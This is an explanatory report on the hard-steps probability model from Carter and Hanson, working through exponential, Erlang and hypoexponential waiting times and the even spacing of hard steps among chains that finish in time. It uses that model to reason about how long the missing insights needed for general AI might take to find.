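# Hard-steps models and the insights still needed for general AI

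## The question and where the model came from

The hard-steps model is a probability model of a process that has to get through several difficult steps, each partly a matter of luck, before a deadline. It gives the timing to expect in cases where the process succeeds. The physicist Brandon Carter built the model in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) to explain why intelligent life took so long to appear on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson extended it in *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay about why the universe looks empty.

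People have since applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Suppose that building general AI, meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, requires a number of ideas that nobody has had yet. Can anyone say when those ideas will come?

A building firm can estimate when it will finish a bridge because it has built other bridges and can list the work that remains. Nobody can list the work needed to find a missing idea, since anyone who could write the full list would more or less have the idea already. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* gives theoretical reasons to expect predicted dates for AI to be poor, and the experts in its database of 95 predictions contradict one another. The hard-steps model lets a forecaster derive a spread of possible dates from cruder assumptions about how many ideas are missing and how hard each one is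 to find. It doesn't remove the difficulty, because it contains nothing about what the ideas are.

In this report, an insight is a new idea needed to reach general AI, as distinct from more computing power or data. A step is one required event in a chain, such as an insight or an evolutionary transition like the origin of cells with a nucleus. A step's rate is its chance of happening per unit of time after all earlier steps are complete, and its expected time is one divided by that rate. The window is the limited time within which the whole chain must be completed. For life on Earth, the window closes when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

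### One undiscovered idea

In the simplest case, only one idea is missing. Researchers are looking for it but can't tell whether they are getting closer, so the chance of finding it is the same every year. If the rate is 0.1 per year, that chance is a little under 10%, and the expected time to find the idea is ten years.

The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. At a rate of λ per year, the probability that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−λt). With a rate of 0.1, that is 37% after ten years, 14% after twenty and 5% after thirty. Half the time the idea is found within about seven years, but occasional very long waits raise the average to ten. The next year is always the most likely one for the discovery, because a discovery in any later year requires the search to fail until then.

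Suppose ten years go by without success. The expected remaining wait is still ten years, and it will still be ten years if another ten go by without success. This property is called memorylessness. Throwing a die works the same way, since a person who has thrown it twenty times without a six is no closer to throwing one. Building a bridge is different, because a firm eight years into a ten-year project should have about two years left.

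Memorylessness is a strong assumption because it means that searchers learn nothing from failed attempts. It holds for someone who has forgotten the code to a safe and punches in numbers at random, but not for someone who tries the codes in order, since each failure leaves fewer codes to try.

The example also assumes that the rate is known. Nobody knows the rate for a real undiscovered idea, so a run of failures suggests that the rate is low. Davidson applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. His definition of AGI is more demanding than the one above. It requires a program, or a collection of narrower programs working together, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He treats each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as a trial with a constant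 but unknown chance of success.

How much a forecaster learns from failure depends on their starting estimate. If they start by treating every possible value of the annual chance of success as equally likely, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, at 1/(n + 2). That is one half before the first year and one in twelve after ten failures. Davidson thinks this starting point is far too optimistic about the first year, for which his central estimate is 1 in 300. In the version of his calculation that treats a calendar year as a trial, the 65 failed years up to the end of 2020 only lower that to about 1 in 365. So if a forecaster expected a very long search from the start, decades of failure shouldn't change their mind much.

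This is compatible with memorylessness. The search is memoryless in the sense that its true rate stays constant, even as the forecaster's estimate of that rate changes.

### Carter's puzzle

Carter arrived at the several-step model from cosmology. In 1974 he had introduced the term "anthropic principle" to warn his colleagues that what people observe of the universe is a biased sample, because they can only observe from places and times where observers can exist. Carter illustrates this with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse, which suggests that mice are the culprits, unless the trap was too small to hold a rat. In that case the farmer would have caught a mouse under either theory and has learned nothing about which is right.

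A bias of this kind is an observation selection effect when some possible outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. The existence of life on Earth is a standard example. It tells us very little about how common life is on similar planets, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where life had started.

Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun's stable, hydrogen-burning life lasts about 10 billion years in total, so humans appeared roughly halfway through it. Carter found it remarkable that the two times were so close. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. If these processes are unrelated, one could easily have taken thousands or millions of times longer than the other.

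He then asked how long evolution would typically need to produce a civilization on a planet like Earth if there were no deadline. If the typical time were much shorter than the Sun's life, humans should have appeared when Earth was young, since he saw no reason for a delay. If the typical time were about the same as the Sun's life, the observation would fit, but only by assuming the coincidence that needed explaining. He would consider this possibility only if the evidence ruled out the alternatives.

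That leaves a typical time much longer than the Sun's life. This is compatible with our existence because observers arise only on the rare planets where evolution goes unusually fast. On most planets, according to Carter, evolution fails to produce anyone before the star gives out. Where observers do arise, there is no reason to expect them very long before that point, since arriving so early would take even more luck. Observers should therefore expect to find an arrival time of the same order as their star's lifetime, as we do with the Sun.

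Carter called this rather strong evidence, though he granted that a probabilistic argument can't be conclusive. The argument implies that civilizations like ours would be exceedingly rare, even if planets like ours were common.

Carter originally assumed that the ageing Sun would make the Earth too hot in about five billion years, which put the appearance of humans about halfway through the window. Newer climate studies indicated that this will happen in only about one billion years, so Carter (2007) revised the figure in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*. On the new estimate, humans appeared about five sixths of the way through the window.

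Carter's argument depends on his dismissal of the first possibility, and critics have challenged that step. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest the kind of delay he couldn't think of. They propose that for much of the Earth's history, its surface was unfit for humans and for some of the stages leading to them, such as multicellular animals. Evolution might then have moved promptly each time the environment allowed it, without any improbable steps. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that their account still has to explain why the great transitions appear roughly evenly spaced in the Earth's history.

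### Where the steps come in

So far the argument implies only that intelligence was unlikely to evolve in time. Carter introduced the steps to explain why evolution should be so slow when natural selection can work quickly. He estimated that a selective advantage of about 1% is enough to cause major changes in a population like ours in well under 100,000 years. If selection had pushed steadily towards a scientific civilization from the start, one would have emerged in a tiny fraction of the time it took.

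Selection favours whatever helps in the current surroundings, which keep changing, and has no distant goal. Most of the time is therefore spent waiting for circumstances in which the next useful feature gives an advantage. Carter modelled each such feature as a step with a fixed chance of occurring per unit of time, so its waiting time is exponential, like that of the undiscovered idea above.

The rates can differ enormously. Even a crude light detector is useful to almost any animal, so eyes should evolve quickly. Wings evolved in only a few lineages, presumably because a rudimentary wing is usually a burden, and freely turning wheels have never evolved in any organism Carter knew of. Steps that are quick compared with the window will almost certainly happen in time, so he left them out of the calculation. He first used the name "critical steps" for those whose expected time is comparable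 to the window or longer. The common term is now "hard steps", which usually refers to steps whose expected time is much longer than the window.

Whether a step is hard thus depends on the time available as well as on the step. Carter explains this with an ordinary die. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy for someone who has hundreds of throws, and hard for someone who has a dozen. (The chance is about one in four with a dozen throws, and well over 99% with three hundred.)

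His 1983 version was deliberately simplified. It assumed that all the critical steps had the same rate and could happen in any order, even though some can only happen after others. He argued that his main conclusions would still hold if the rates differed and the order was fixed.

When Carter presented the work, W. H. McCrea of the University of Sussex objected that it seemed almost as though evolution had to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the future cut-off had no influence on how humans evolved. Even without the cut-off, a few civilizations would appear as early as ours did. Most would appear far later, and the cut-off's only effect is to remove those from the sample.

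### Hanson's extension

Hanson was instead trying to explain why we see no other advanced civilizations. In *The Great Filter* he argues that a sufficiently advanced civilization would probably spread across its galaxy and beyond, visibly changing the places it settled. Yet none of the billion trillion or so stars in our past universe seems to have given rise to one. At least one step between dead matter and an expanding civilization must therefore be very improbable, and he calls the total improbability the Great Filter. It matters a good deal whether the filter lies behind us, in our evolution, or still ahead. Carter's model offered a way to look for the part of the filter behind us.

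Hanson restricts the model to what he calls trial-and-error steps, where "failure today does not much affect the chances for success tomorrow". He contrasts these with events that get only one chance. For example, if life needs a certain type of solar system, that is settled when the system forms, and waiting longer does not help. The steps in his model come in a fixed order, with the search for each one beginning only when the previous one is complete, and they can differ in difficulty.

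Carter had tried to explain one date, the arrival of civilization. Hanson's main change was to ask when each step should have happened on a planet that completed them all in time. He found that the hard steps should be evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty, which gave people a prediction to check against the fossil record. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) also shows that, once one allows for the selection effect, life's early appearance on Earth is compatible with a hard first step as well as an easy one. This weakened the popular inference that life starts easily because it appeared early.

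### From evolution to AI

The model is attractive for AI because research is somewhat similar. Nobody can schedule a conceptual breakthrough, and some ideas only become thinkable, or worth looking for, after others are in place. If general AI needs a few insights that are very hard to find, waiting for them would take up nearly all of the remaining time, and the many easier problems would hardly affect the date. Davidson considers a version of his forecast in which researchers must reach several goals in sequence. This mainly lowers the chance of success in the field's early decades. The model is also attractive because evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, so the number of hard steps it needed might indicate how many obstacles AI researchers face.

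The model is far from a perfect fit for AI research. The Sun's lifetime limits how long evolution has, and AI research has no obvious equivalent deadline. Carter also reasoned backwards from a completed chain of steps, while anyone forecasting general AI has to reason forwards without knowing how many steps are left or whether the chain will ever be complete.

Some people think no insight is missing and expect existing methods to reach general AI with more computing power, more data and a lot of engineering. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* lists the questions each side would want to answer. Those who think computation is the obstacle would ask how much it would take to train AGI and when that will become affordable, and the others would ask which specific problems remain and how long they will take to solve. If computation is all that is lacking, the date of general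 AI depends on things like chip production and investment, which the hard-steps model does not describe.

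## How long a chain of steps takes: the Erlang model

Suppose that general AI needs several more insights, and that researchers can start looking for each one only after finding the one before it. The total time is then the sum of the separate waits. Four insights with an expected wait of five years each would take twenty years on average, the same as a single insight with an expected wait of twenty years. But the chance that all four arrive within five years is only about 2%, compared with 22% for the single insight, because finishing that early requires several short waits instead of one.

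### Adding up the waits

Each of the four insights has a rate λ of 0.2 per year, so the average wait for each is 1/λ, or five years. The averages add, so a chain of n insights takes n/λ on average, which is twenty years for four. The standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the average, grows more slowly. For one exponential wait it equals the average, five years, so the variance, which is its square, is 25. The variances of independent waits also add, so four insights have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of ten years. In general, the standard deviation for n insights is √n/λ. A single insight with an average wait of twenty years has a standard deviation of twenty years. The chain is more predictable because a short wait for one insight often offsets a long wait for another.

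To get the full distribution, it is easier to count discoveries than to add up waits. Imagine that researchers carry on after the fourth insight and keep finding new ones at the same rate. The number they have found by year t then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so the chance of exactly k discoveries is e^(−λt)(λt)^k/k!. The chain is complete by year t if this count has reached n. Subtracting the chances of all the smaller counts from one gives

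P(complete by t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

In the example, the average number of discoveries by year ten is two. The chance of no discoveries is 14%, of one 27%, of two 27%, of three 18%, and of four or more 14%.

The chain finishes at time t if researchers have exactly n − 1 insights just before t and find the last one at t. The probability density is therefore the Poisson probability of n − 1 discoveries multiplied by λ, which gives λ(λt)^(n−1)e^(−λt)/(n−1)!. This is the Erlang distribution, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang. It peaks at (n − 1)/λ, so the most likely time to find the last of the four insights is around year fifteen.

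| Years from now | One insight expected in 20 years | Four insights in order, 5 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% |
| 30 | 78% | 85% |
| 40 | 86% | 96% |

After nearly 24 years, the chain becomes more likely than the single insight to have finished. In the middle 80% of outcomes, the chain finishes between about year 9 and year 33, and the single insight arrives between about year 2 and year 46. So a forecaster who splits one big obstacle into four smaller ones, without changing the average total wait, should become more pessimistic about the next decade and less worried about a very long wait.

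### The first few years

When λt is small, the chance of finishing is roughly (λt)^n/n!, so with four insights, doubling the time should multiply the chance by about 2⁴, or 16. Between year one and year two, the chance rises about fourteenfold, from 0.006% to 0.08%. The approximation soon fails, and between year five and year ten the chance rises only about 7.5-fold.

If the rates differ, the product of the rates replaces λ^n. Carter's version of this rule includes a multiplying factor that depends on whether the steps must happen in a fixed order. He describes the factor as of order one, but for a fixed order it is 1/n!, which is 1/24 for four steps and 1/720 for six. This does not affect his argument, because the factor cancels out when one considers only chains that finished in time.

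In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues work out how other kinds of events in the chain affect this power law. A fixed delay shortens the time available for the search. For instance, if general AI also required two years of testing after the last insight, the chance of having it by year ten would fall from 14% to 8%. An event that has only one chance to happen multiplies the probability by a constant but doesn't change the exponent. Easy steps don't change the exponent either, and mostly use up some time.

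Some events raise the power by more than one. Hanson and colleagues give the example of a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach all at once. If the number of available designs for each part grows steadily and evolution combines them at random, the chance of finding the right combination grows as the fourth power of time. This event then counts as four hard steps, so the power that fits a set of dates need not equal the number of events a historian would list.

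### Steps of unequal difficulty

Real insights are unlikely to be equally hard. When the rates differ, the total time follows a hypoexponential distribution. The average is still the sum of the expected times and the variance is still the sum of their squares. For the case where every rate is different, Yanev (2022), in *On characterization of the exponential distribution via hypoexponential distributions*, gives the density as a weighted sum of the separate exponential densities. The same weights give the chance that the chain is still unfinished at time t:

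P(unfinished at t) = w₁e^(−λ₁t) + … + wₙe^(−λₙt),

where wᵢ is the product of λⱼ/(λⱼ − λᵢ) over all the other steps j. Some of the weights are negative, but they always add up to one. The formula breaks down if two rates are equal, because it then divides by zero.

Suppose three of the four insights take two years on average and the fourth takes fourteen. The average total is still twenty years, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to 14.4 years. The chance of finishing is 5% by year five, 25% by year ten and 62% by year twenty. These figures lie between those for the equal chain and the single insight, and they move closer to the single-insight figures as one step takes up more of the total. For a given average total, the finishing time is most predictable when all the steps have the same average length.

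The order of the steps doesn't affect these figures, because the waits add up to the same total in any order. But partway through, a forecaster should expect a much shorter remaining wait if the hard insight came first.

Biologists use similar models for the stages a cell goes through before it divides. According to Yanev, the version with identical stages is mathematically convenient, but several other distributions have fitted cell-cycle times better, and one of the best adds a final stage with its own rate to a series of identical stages.

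### How the hazard changes

The hazard of a chain is the chance per year that it finishes now, given that it hasn't finished yet. For a single insight with an expected time of twenty years, the hazard stays at 5% a year. For the four insights, it starts at zero because nobody can complete four steps in an instant. It reaches 1.3% a year at year five and 4.2% at year ten, and passes the single insight's 5% shortly after year eleven. It then reaches 9% at year twenty and 13.5% at year forty, and continues to rise slowly towards 20%.

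Technion's *Hazard Rate Functions* (2005), a teaching note on how long it takes to serve customers, explains this shape. A job made of several stages can only end from certain stages, so its hazard depends on which stage it has probably reached. A chain can only end from its last step, so its hazard is that step's rate multiplied by the probability that only that step remains. If the four insights are still incomplete at year ten, there is a 21% chance that only one is missing, and multiplying this by the rate of 0.2 gives the 4.2% above. If they are still incomplete at year twenty, the chance that only one is missing has risen to 45%.

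In any chain of this kind, the hazard levels off at the rate of the slowest step, wherever that step comes. The Technion note warns that the hazard does not approach the last step's rate when an earlier step is slower. Take a chain of two insights, where the first has an expected time of twenty years and the second five. If the chain is still incomplete after a very long time, most likely nobody has found the first insight. The probability that only the second is missing levels off at 25%. The hazard therefore levels off at 25% of the second insight's rate of 0.2 per year, which is 0.05, the rate of the first insight.

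A chain with known, constant rates can't have a falling hazard either. Barlow and Proschan proved in 1975 that if the hazard of each independent wait never falls, the hazard of their sum never falls, a result that Ross, Shanthikumar and Zhu (2005) recall in *On Increasing-Failure-Rate Random Variables*. So for someone who knows only that the chain is incomplete, the expected remaining wait shrinks as time passes. In the example it is 20 years at the start, 12 years at year ten and 9 years at year twenty, and it never gets below five. It shrinks more slowly than the time left on a bridge being built to schedule, whereas the expected wait for a single undiscovered idea, found at a constant rate, doesn't shrink at all.

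### Whether anyone can see the steps

The hazard figures assume that nobody can tell how many steps are complete. This might be true of AI research if people recognise which ideas were essential only after they have built the system. If each step is visible when it happens, the forecast depends on the number of steps left and not on the date.

| Insights found so far | Expected time left | Chance of finishing in the next five years |
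|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 2% |
| One | 15 years | 8% |
| Two | 10 years | 26% |
| Three | 5 years | 63% |

A forecaster who can't see the steps has to average over these rows. This gives a 24% chance of finishing in the next five years at year ten, and a 39% chance at year twenty. Suppose two forecasters use the same model and rates, and after twenty years nobody has found even the first insight. The forecaster who can see this still puts the chance at 2%, the same as at the start. The one who can't see it puts the chance at 39%, because they expect most of the work to be complete by then.

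Davidson's model of AGI shows the same effect. One version requires several separate achievements, in any order, and assumes only that at least one was still missing at the end of 2020. With his central inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if there is one achievement, 5.4% if there are two and 6.9% if there are a hundred. Adding achievements would otherwise make AGI harder to reach, so he adjusts the difficulty of each one to keep the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. The extra achievements still make success in the early decades less likely, so more of that fixed chance falls later.

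Davidson's sequential version behaves similarly, with a longer slow start. With ten steps, its yearly chance of success takes about fifty years to overtake that of the model with no separate steps. After that the two stay within a factor of about two of each other, because Davidson does not assume how many steps remain and allows that there may be only one. He notes that assuming several are still missing could lower the forecast. He did not assume this because it would have meant judging the state of AI research, which his method deliberately leaves out.

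### Working on several insights at once

Some insights may not depend on each other. If researchers can look for all four from the start and find each at a rate of 0.2 per year, the total time is the longest of the four waits instead of their sum. The chance that they have any particular insight by year t is 1 − e^(−0.2t), so the chance that they have all four is that number raised to the fourth power, or 16% by year five, 56% by year ten and 93% by year twenty.

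The easiest way to find the average total time is to add up the average wait for each successive discovery. While all four insights are missing, four searches are running and the first success comes at a combined rate of 0.8 per year. Then three searches remain, with a combined rate of 0.6, and so on, as Ross and colleagues describe for machine parts that wear out side by side. The average waits are 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5 years, which add up to about 10.4 years, with nearly half of that time spent waiting for the last insight.

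The parallel search is therefore mathematically also a chain, with rates that fall from 0.8 to 0.2. *Escape probabilities of compound renewal processes with drift* (2019), a paper that applies these distributions to insurance, lists it as a special case of the hypoexponential. So it is impossible to tell from the total time alone whether four searches with equal rates ran in parallel or four with unequal rates ran one after another.

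If the parallel searches have different rates, the hazard can fall as well as rise. In the Technion note's example, a person and a computer work on two tasks at the same time, and one task takes twice as long as the other on average. The hazard rises at first because it becomes more likely that at least one task is complete. Later it falls, because any task still unfinished is probably the slow one.

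The saving from twenty years to 10.4 assumes that the four searches don't compete for the same people. Working in any order saves time only if it lets more people work usefully at once. A fixed group of researchers might instead split into four teams, each with a rate proportional to its size. If each team that succeeds joins those still searching, the combined rate stays at 0.2 per year and the average is twenty years again. If successful teams stop work instead, the average is nearly 42 years.

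### When the rates are uncertain

So far we have assumed that the rate is known to be 0.2 per year. Suppose instead that a forecaster believes all four insights are about equally hard, and considers it equally likely that the expected time is two years for each of them or eight years for each. The chain still takes twenty years on average, but the standard deviation rises from 10 years to 16.7, because the forecaster is now unsure about the difficulty as well as the luck.

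The chance of success by year five rises from 2% to 12%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the insights are easy. The chance that the chain is still incomplete after forty years also rises, from 4% to 13%, because the insights may be hard. Putting the average rate or the average expected time into the Erlang formula would miss both effects. The forecaster has to calculate the full distribution for each possible rate and then average the results.

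When the steps share an uncertain rate, the time one step takes is also evidence about how long the others will take. If the first insight takes only one year, the two-year theory becomes more likely, and the expected time for each remaining insight drops from five years to 3.6. If it takes fifteen years, the expected time rises to 7.9. With three insights to go, the forecast is about 11 more years in the first case and 24 in the second. If the forecaster had known that insights take five years on average, the forecast would have been fifteen years in both cases. The times of any two steps have a correlation of about 0.21, even though finding one insight doesn't speed up or slow down the search for another.

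The size of this adjustment depends on how confident the forecaster was in the starting estimate. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's model by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives an example with a single search. Two forecasters start with a 1 in 100 chance of success in the next year. After a hundred failed years, the less confident one lowers this to 1 in 200, and the more confident one only to 1 in 110.

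The correlation disappears if the forecaster is uncertain about each insight separately, so that one might be easy and the next hard. Good and bad surprises then partly cancel, and the standard deviation in the example falls from 16.7 years to 13.1. Davidson's versions with several steps make this assumption, under which solving two problems easily is no evidence that the third will be easy. He calls the assumption fairly unrealistic, though he thinks it need only be roughly true of two of the requirements for his model to be useful. The difficulties are presumably partly correlated, since the insights would come from the same field but needn't resemble each other.

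When the shared rate is uncertain, the hazard no longer has to keep rising. In the example, it climbs to about 7.5% a year around year seven, as it would for a chain of easy insights. It then falls to about 4% by year eighteen, because the lack of success suggests that the insights are hard. After that it rises again, towards the 12.5% a year that a chain of hard insights eventually reaches. Time without success suggests both that researchers have completed more of the steps, which raises the hazard, and that the steps are harder than they seemed, which lowers it.

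The two-value example still limits how long the wait is likely to be, because no insight has an expected time of more than eight years. If much lower rates are possible, very long waits become far more likely. In Davidson's basic model, with his central starting chance of 1 in 300 per year, the chance that AGI has still not been developed after N years is 299/(299 + N). This chance is one half after 299 years and 9% after 2,990 years. An exponential distribution with the same median would give 0.1% after 2,990 years.

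### When the number of steps is uncertain

Nobody knows how many insights are missing either, and this uncertainty can cancel the effect of needing a chain of them. Suppose each insight still has an expected time of five years, but each one found has a one in four chance of being the last one needed. The average number of insights is still four. Researchers now complete the chain at a rate of 0.2 times one quarter, or 0.05 per year. The total time therefore has exactly the same distribution as the wait for a single insight expected in twenty years, and the chance of success by year five is 22%, compared with 2% when exactly four insights are needed. About 70% of that 22% comes from cases in which one insight was enough.

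However many insights researchers have already found, this forecaster's expected number still missing stays at four until they find the last one.

The hazard stays constant here only because the insights are equally hard. Ross and colleagues prove a more general result that covers chains of this kind, where each step has the same chance of being the last. The hazard never falls if each step is easier than the one before, and never rises if each is harder. A forecaster who expects the easiest insights to come first should therefore grow less hopeful, or at least no more hopeful, as the search goes on.

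## How success within a limited time evens out the steps

The forecasts above start from an unfinished chain and depend heavily on the rates. Among chains that finished before a deadline, the rates have much less effect on how long each step took. With four insights that take five years each on average, the chance of finding all four within one year was 0.006%. In the rare cases where this happens, each insight takes a little over ten weeks on average, and about the same amount of time is left at the end of the year. If one of the insights had an expected time of fifty years instead of five, success within the year would be about ten times rarer, but when it happened, the harder insight would still take about ten weeks on average.

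Hanson noticed this even spacing. It appears when a chain of hard steps finishes within the window, even though each step was expected to take much longer than that.

### A single hard step

Suppose someone tries to open a combination lock by entering numbers at random, without keeping track of earlier attempts. This takes 100 hours on average, and they have one hour. The chance of opening the lock in the first minute is about 1 in 6,000. The chance of opening it in the last minute is only 1% lower, because there is a 99% chance that the lock is still closed when that minute begins. So if the person succeeds, the lock is about equally likely to have opened in any minute of the hour, and the average time is about half an hour.

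A lock that takes 10,000 hours to open on average is about a hundred times less likely to open within an hour than one that takes 100 hours. When either lock does open within the hour, it takes about half an hour on average. Making a hard lock harder therefore makes success within the hour rarer but barely changes how long a success takes.

For a step with rate λ that finishes within a window T, the probability density of its finishing time is λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)). As λT gets smaller, this approaches 1/T, which doesn't depend on the rate. The approximation is good even for moderately hard steps. Given success, the average time is 49% of the window if the expected time is ten windows, 46% if it is two, and 42% if it is one. If the expected time is only a tenth of the window, the average is 10% of the window, the same as without a deadline.

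### Why the rates cancel

Now take n hard steps in a fixed order, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the times they take. The probability density for any particular set of times is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ).

In a successful chain, these times add up to less than T. Since every step is hard, each λt is then close to zero and each exponential factor is close to one. The density is therefore about λ₁λ₂…λₙ for every set of times that adds up to less than T.

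Conditioning on success means dividing this by the total chance of success, which is λ₁λ₂…λₙ multiplied by Tⁿ/n!, the volume of all the sets of times that fit in the window. The rates cancel, leaving n!/Tⁿ. This is a constant, so every way of dividing the window into n steps and a leftover time is equally likely.

Marking n points at random on a line of length T gives the same pattern. From left to right, the points represent the dates on which the steps finish. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps, one for each step and one for the leftover time.

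We can find the average gap by marking n + 1 random points on a ring of circumference T. The points divide the ring into n + 1 arcs, and nothing distinguishes one arc from another, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1). If we cut the ring at one of the points and straighten it, the other n points lie at random on a line of length T, and the arcs become the gaps. The leftover time therefore has the same average as each of the steps, even though nobody is searching during it.

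Because the rates cancel, the result holds even when nobody knows them. To apply it to a past success, one only needs to be confident that the steps were hard. Hanson and colleagues make a similar point about combining planets where evolution runs at different speeds. Planets with faster evolution produce more successes, but the chance of success still grows as the same power of the time available.

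### When each step happens

For step r to happen at time t, r − 1 of the random points must fall before t, one must fall at t, and the other n − r must fall between t and the end of the window. Counting the ways to assign the points to these places gives the density

n!/[(r − 1)!(n − r)!] × t^(r−1)(T − t)^(n−r)/Tⁿ.

*Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (Lingam and Loeb, 2018) gives the formula in this form. In 2007, Carter printed t − T instead of T − t, which would make the density negative whenever an odd number of steps remain. This is evidently a misprint, since the averages and peaks he gives match the correct formula.

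Step r happens on average at rT/(n + 1). Its most likely time is different, at (r − 1)T/(n − 1) when there is more than one step. With five hard steps, the dates as shares of the window are:

| Step | Average time | Most likely time | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 2% to 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 11% to 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 42% to 89% |
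| 5 | 83% | 100% | 63% to 98% |

The ranges overlap so much that a single date is weak evidence of which step it belongs to. An event halfway through the window could easily be the second, third or fourth step.

The chance that step r has happened by time t is the chance that at least r of the n random points fall before t. For example, the third of five steps has a 16% chance of happening in the first 30% of the window. For the last step, all n points must fall before t, so the chance is (t/T)ⁿ.

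The leftover time therefore gives some evidence about the number of hard steps. With n hard steps, the chance that at least L of the total time T remains after success is (1 − L/T)ⁿ. If twelve minutes of an hour remain, five hard steps would leave at least that much in 33% of successes, ten steps in 11%, and twenty steps in only 1%. The evidence against a short chain is weaker, because even a single hard step leaves twelve minutes or less in 20% of successes.

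### Five locks

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, an article about what human evolution implies for AI, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote an example Hanson used to explain the result. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick.

Without a deadline, the times taken might be 0.00881, 0.0823, 1.096, 15.93 and 200.4 hours. Anyone who saw these figures could guess which lock each belonged to and roughly how hard each lock was. Now suppose everyone gets one hour for all five locks, and we only hear about those who succeed. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The times for one success might be 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three are too similar to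 match to their locks.

Hanson's *The Great Filter* gives average times for the successful attempts. *Five Locks*, an online probability puzzle, uses a similar set-up with a half-hour time limit. In the puzzle's simulation, 162,767 of 200 million attempts succeeded.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average if all open within one hour | Expected time (seconds) | Average if all open within half an hour |
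|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 5 | 5 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 | 50 | 49 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 | 500 | 372 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 | 5,000 | 457 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 | 50,000 | 460 |
| Leftover time | – | 0.24 | – | 458 |

In the table, the puzzle's leftover time is half an hour minus its five averages. In both versions the five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, but successful attempts spend almost exactly the same time on each. Shulman and Bostrom add that even if one lock took a million years on average, successful attempts would still open it in an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

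The result also doesn't depend on memorylessness, because the lock-picker in the puzzle never tries the same combination twice. If there is time to try only a small fraction of the combinations, the lock-picker is still about equally likely to find the right one at any moment. The even spacing requires only that this chance stay roughly constant over the available time.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, Carter proved the result in 1983 for steps of equal difficulty, and Hanson confirmed by simulation that it is approximately true for steps of unequal difficulty.

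### Why easy steps keep their own durations

An easy step usually finishes long before the deadline, so requiring the whole chain to succeed in time rules out few of the step's possible durations. In the example, the one-dial lock takes an average of 0.0096 hours in successful attempts, compared with 0.01 hours without that requirement.

The small reduction happens because a quick easy step leaves more time for the hard ones. If the easy step takes time t, the chance of completing n hard steps before the time limit T is proportional to (T − t)ⁿ. When t is small, this falls off roughly as e^(−nt/T). The easy step's own density falls off as e^(−λt), so together they act like a step with rate λ + n/T. The two-dial lock has a rate of 10 per hour. Counting the three more difficult locks as hard raises this to 13, which gives an average of 0.077 hours, compared with 0.075 in Hanson's simulation.

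The three-dial lock's expected time equals the window, so it is neither hard nor easy, and its average of 0.20 hours is a little below that of each hard lock. The first three locks together average about 0.28 hours. The remaining 0.72 hours divide equally among the two hard locks and the leftover time.

In the general formula from Hanson and colleagues, each hard step and the leftover time average (T − E)/(n + 1), where T is the length of the window, E is the sum of the expected times of the easy steps, and n is the number of hard steps. Short easy steps barely change this average, however many different problems they involve, but many moderately quick ones could use up much of the window.

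So the time a hard step took is almost no evidence of how difficult it was, though for an easy step it is some evidence. If one hard step took twice as long as another, we can't infer that the slower one was harder.

### Even on average, uneven in practice

The gaps between hard steps have the same average over many successful chains, but in any one chain they usually differ a lot. People sometimes misread the result as a prediction that hard steps come at regular intervals.

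Five hard steps divide the window into six gaps. Sorted from longest to shortest within each successful chain, these gaps average 41%, 24%, 16%, 10%, 6% and 3% of the window. In a one-hour window, the longest gap averages about 24 minutes and the shortest less than two, although each step taken separately averages ten.

These figures come from the same calculation used for the parallel searches above. The six gaps behave like six independent exponential waits with equal rates, scaled so that they add up to the window. The shortest gap averages 1/36 of the window. The second shortest is longer by an average of 1/30 of the window, and the remaining increases, in order of gap length, average 1/24, 1/18, 1/12 and 1/6.

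The chance that a given gap exceeds a fraction x of the window is (1 − x)⁵. The average and standard deviation of a gap's length are 17% and 14% of the window. A gap is less than half the average length 35% of the time and more than double it 13% of the time. All six gaps are at least half the average length in only about 3% of successful chains. A chain with five hard steps at nearly regular intervals would therefore be unusual, and might suggest that something other than hard steps had determined their timing.

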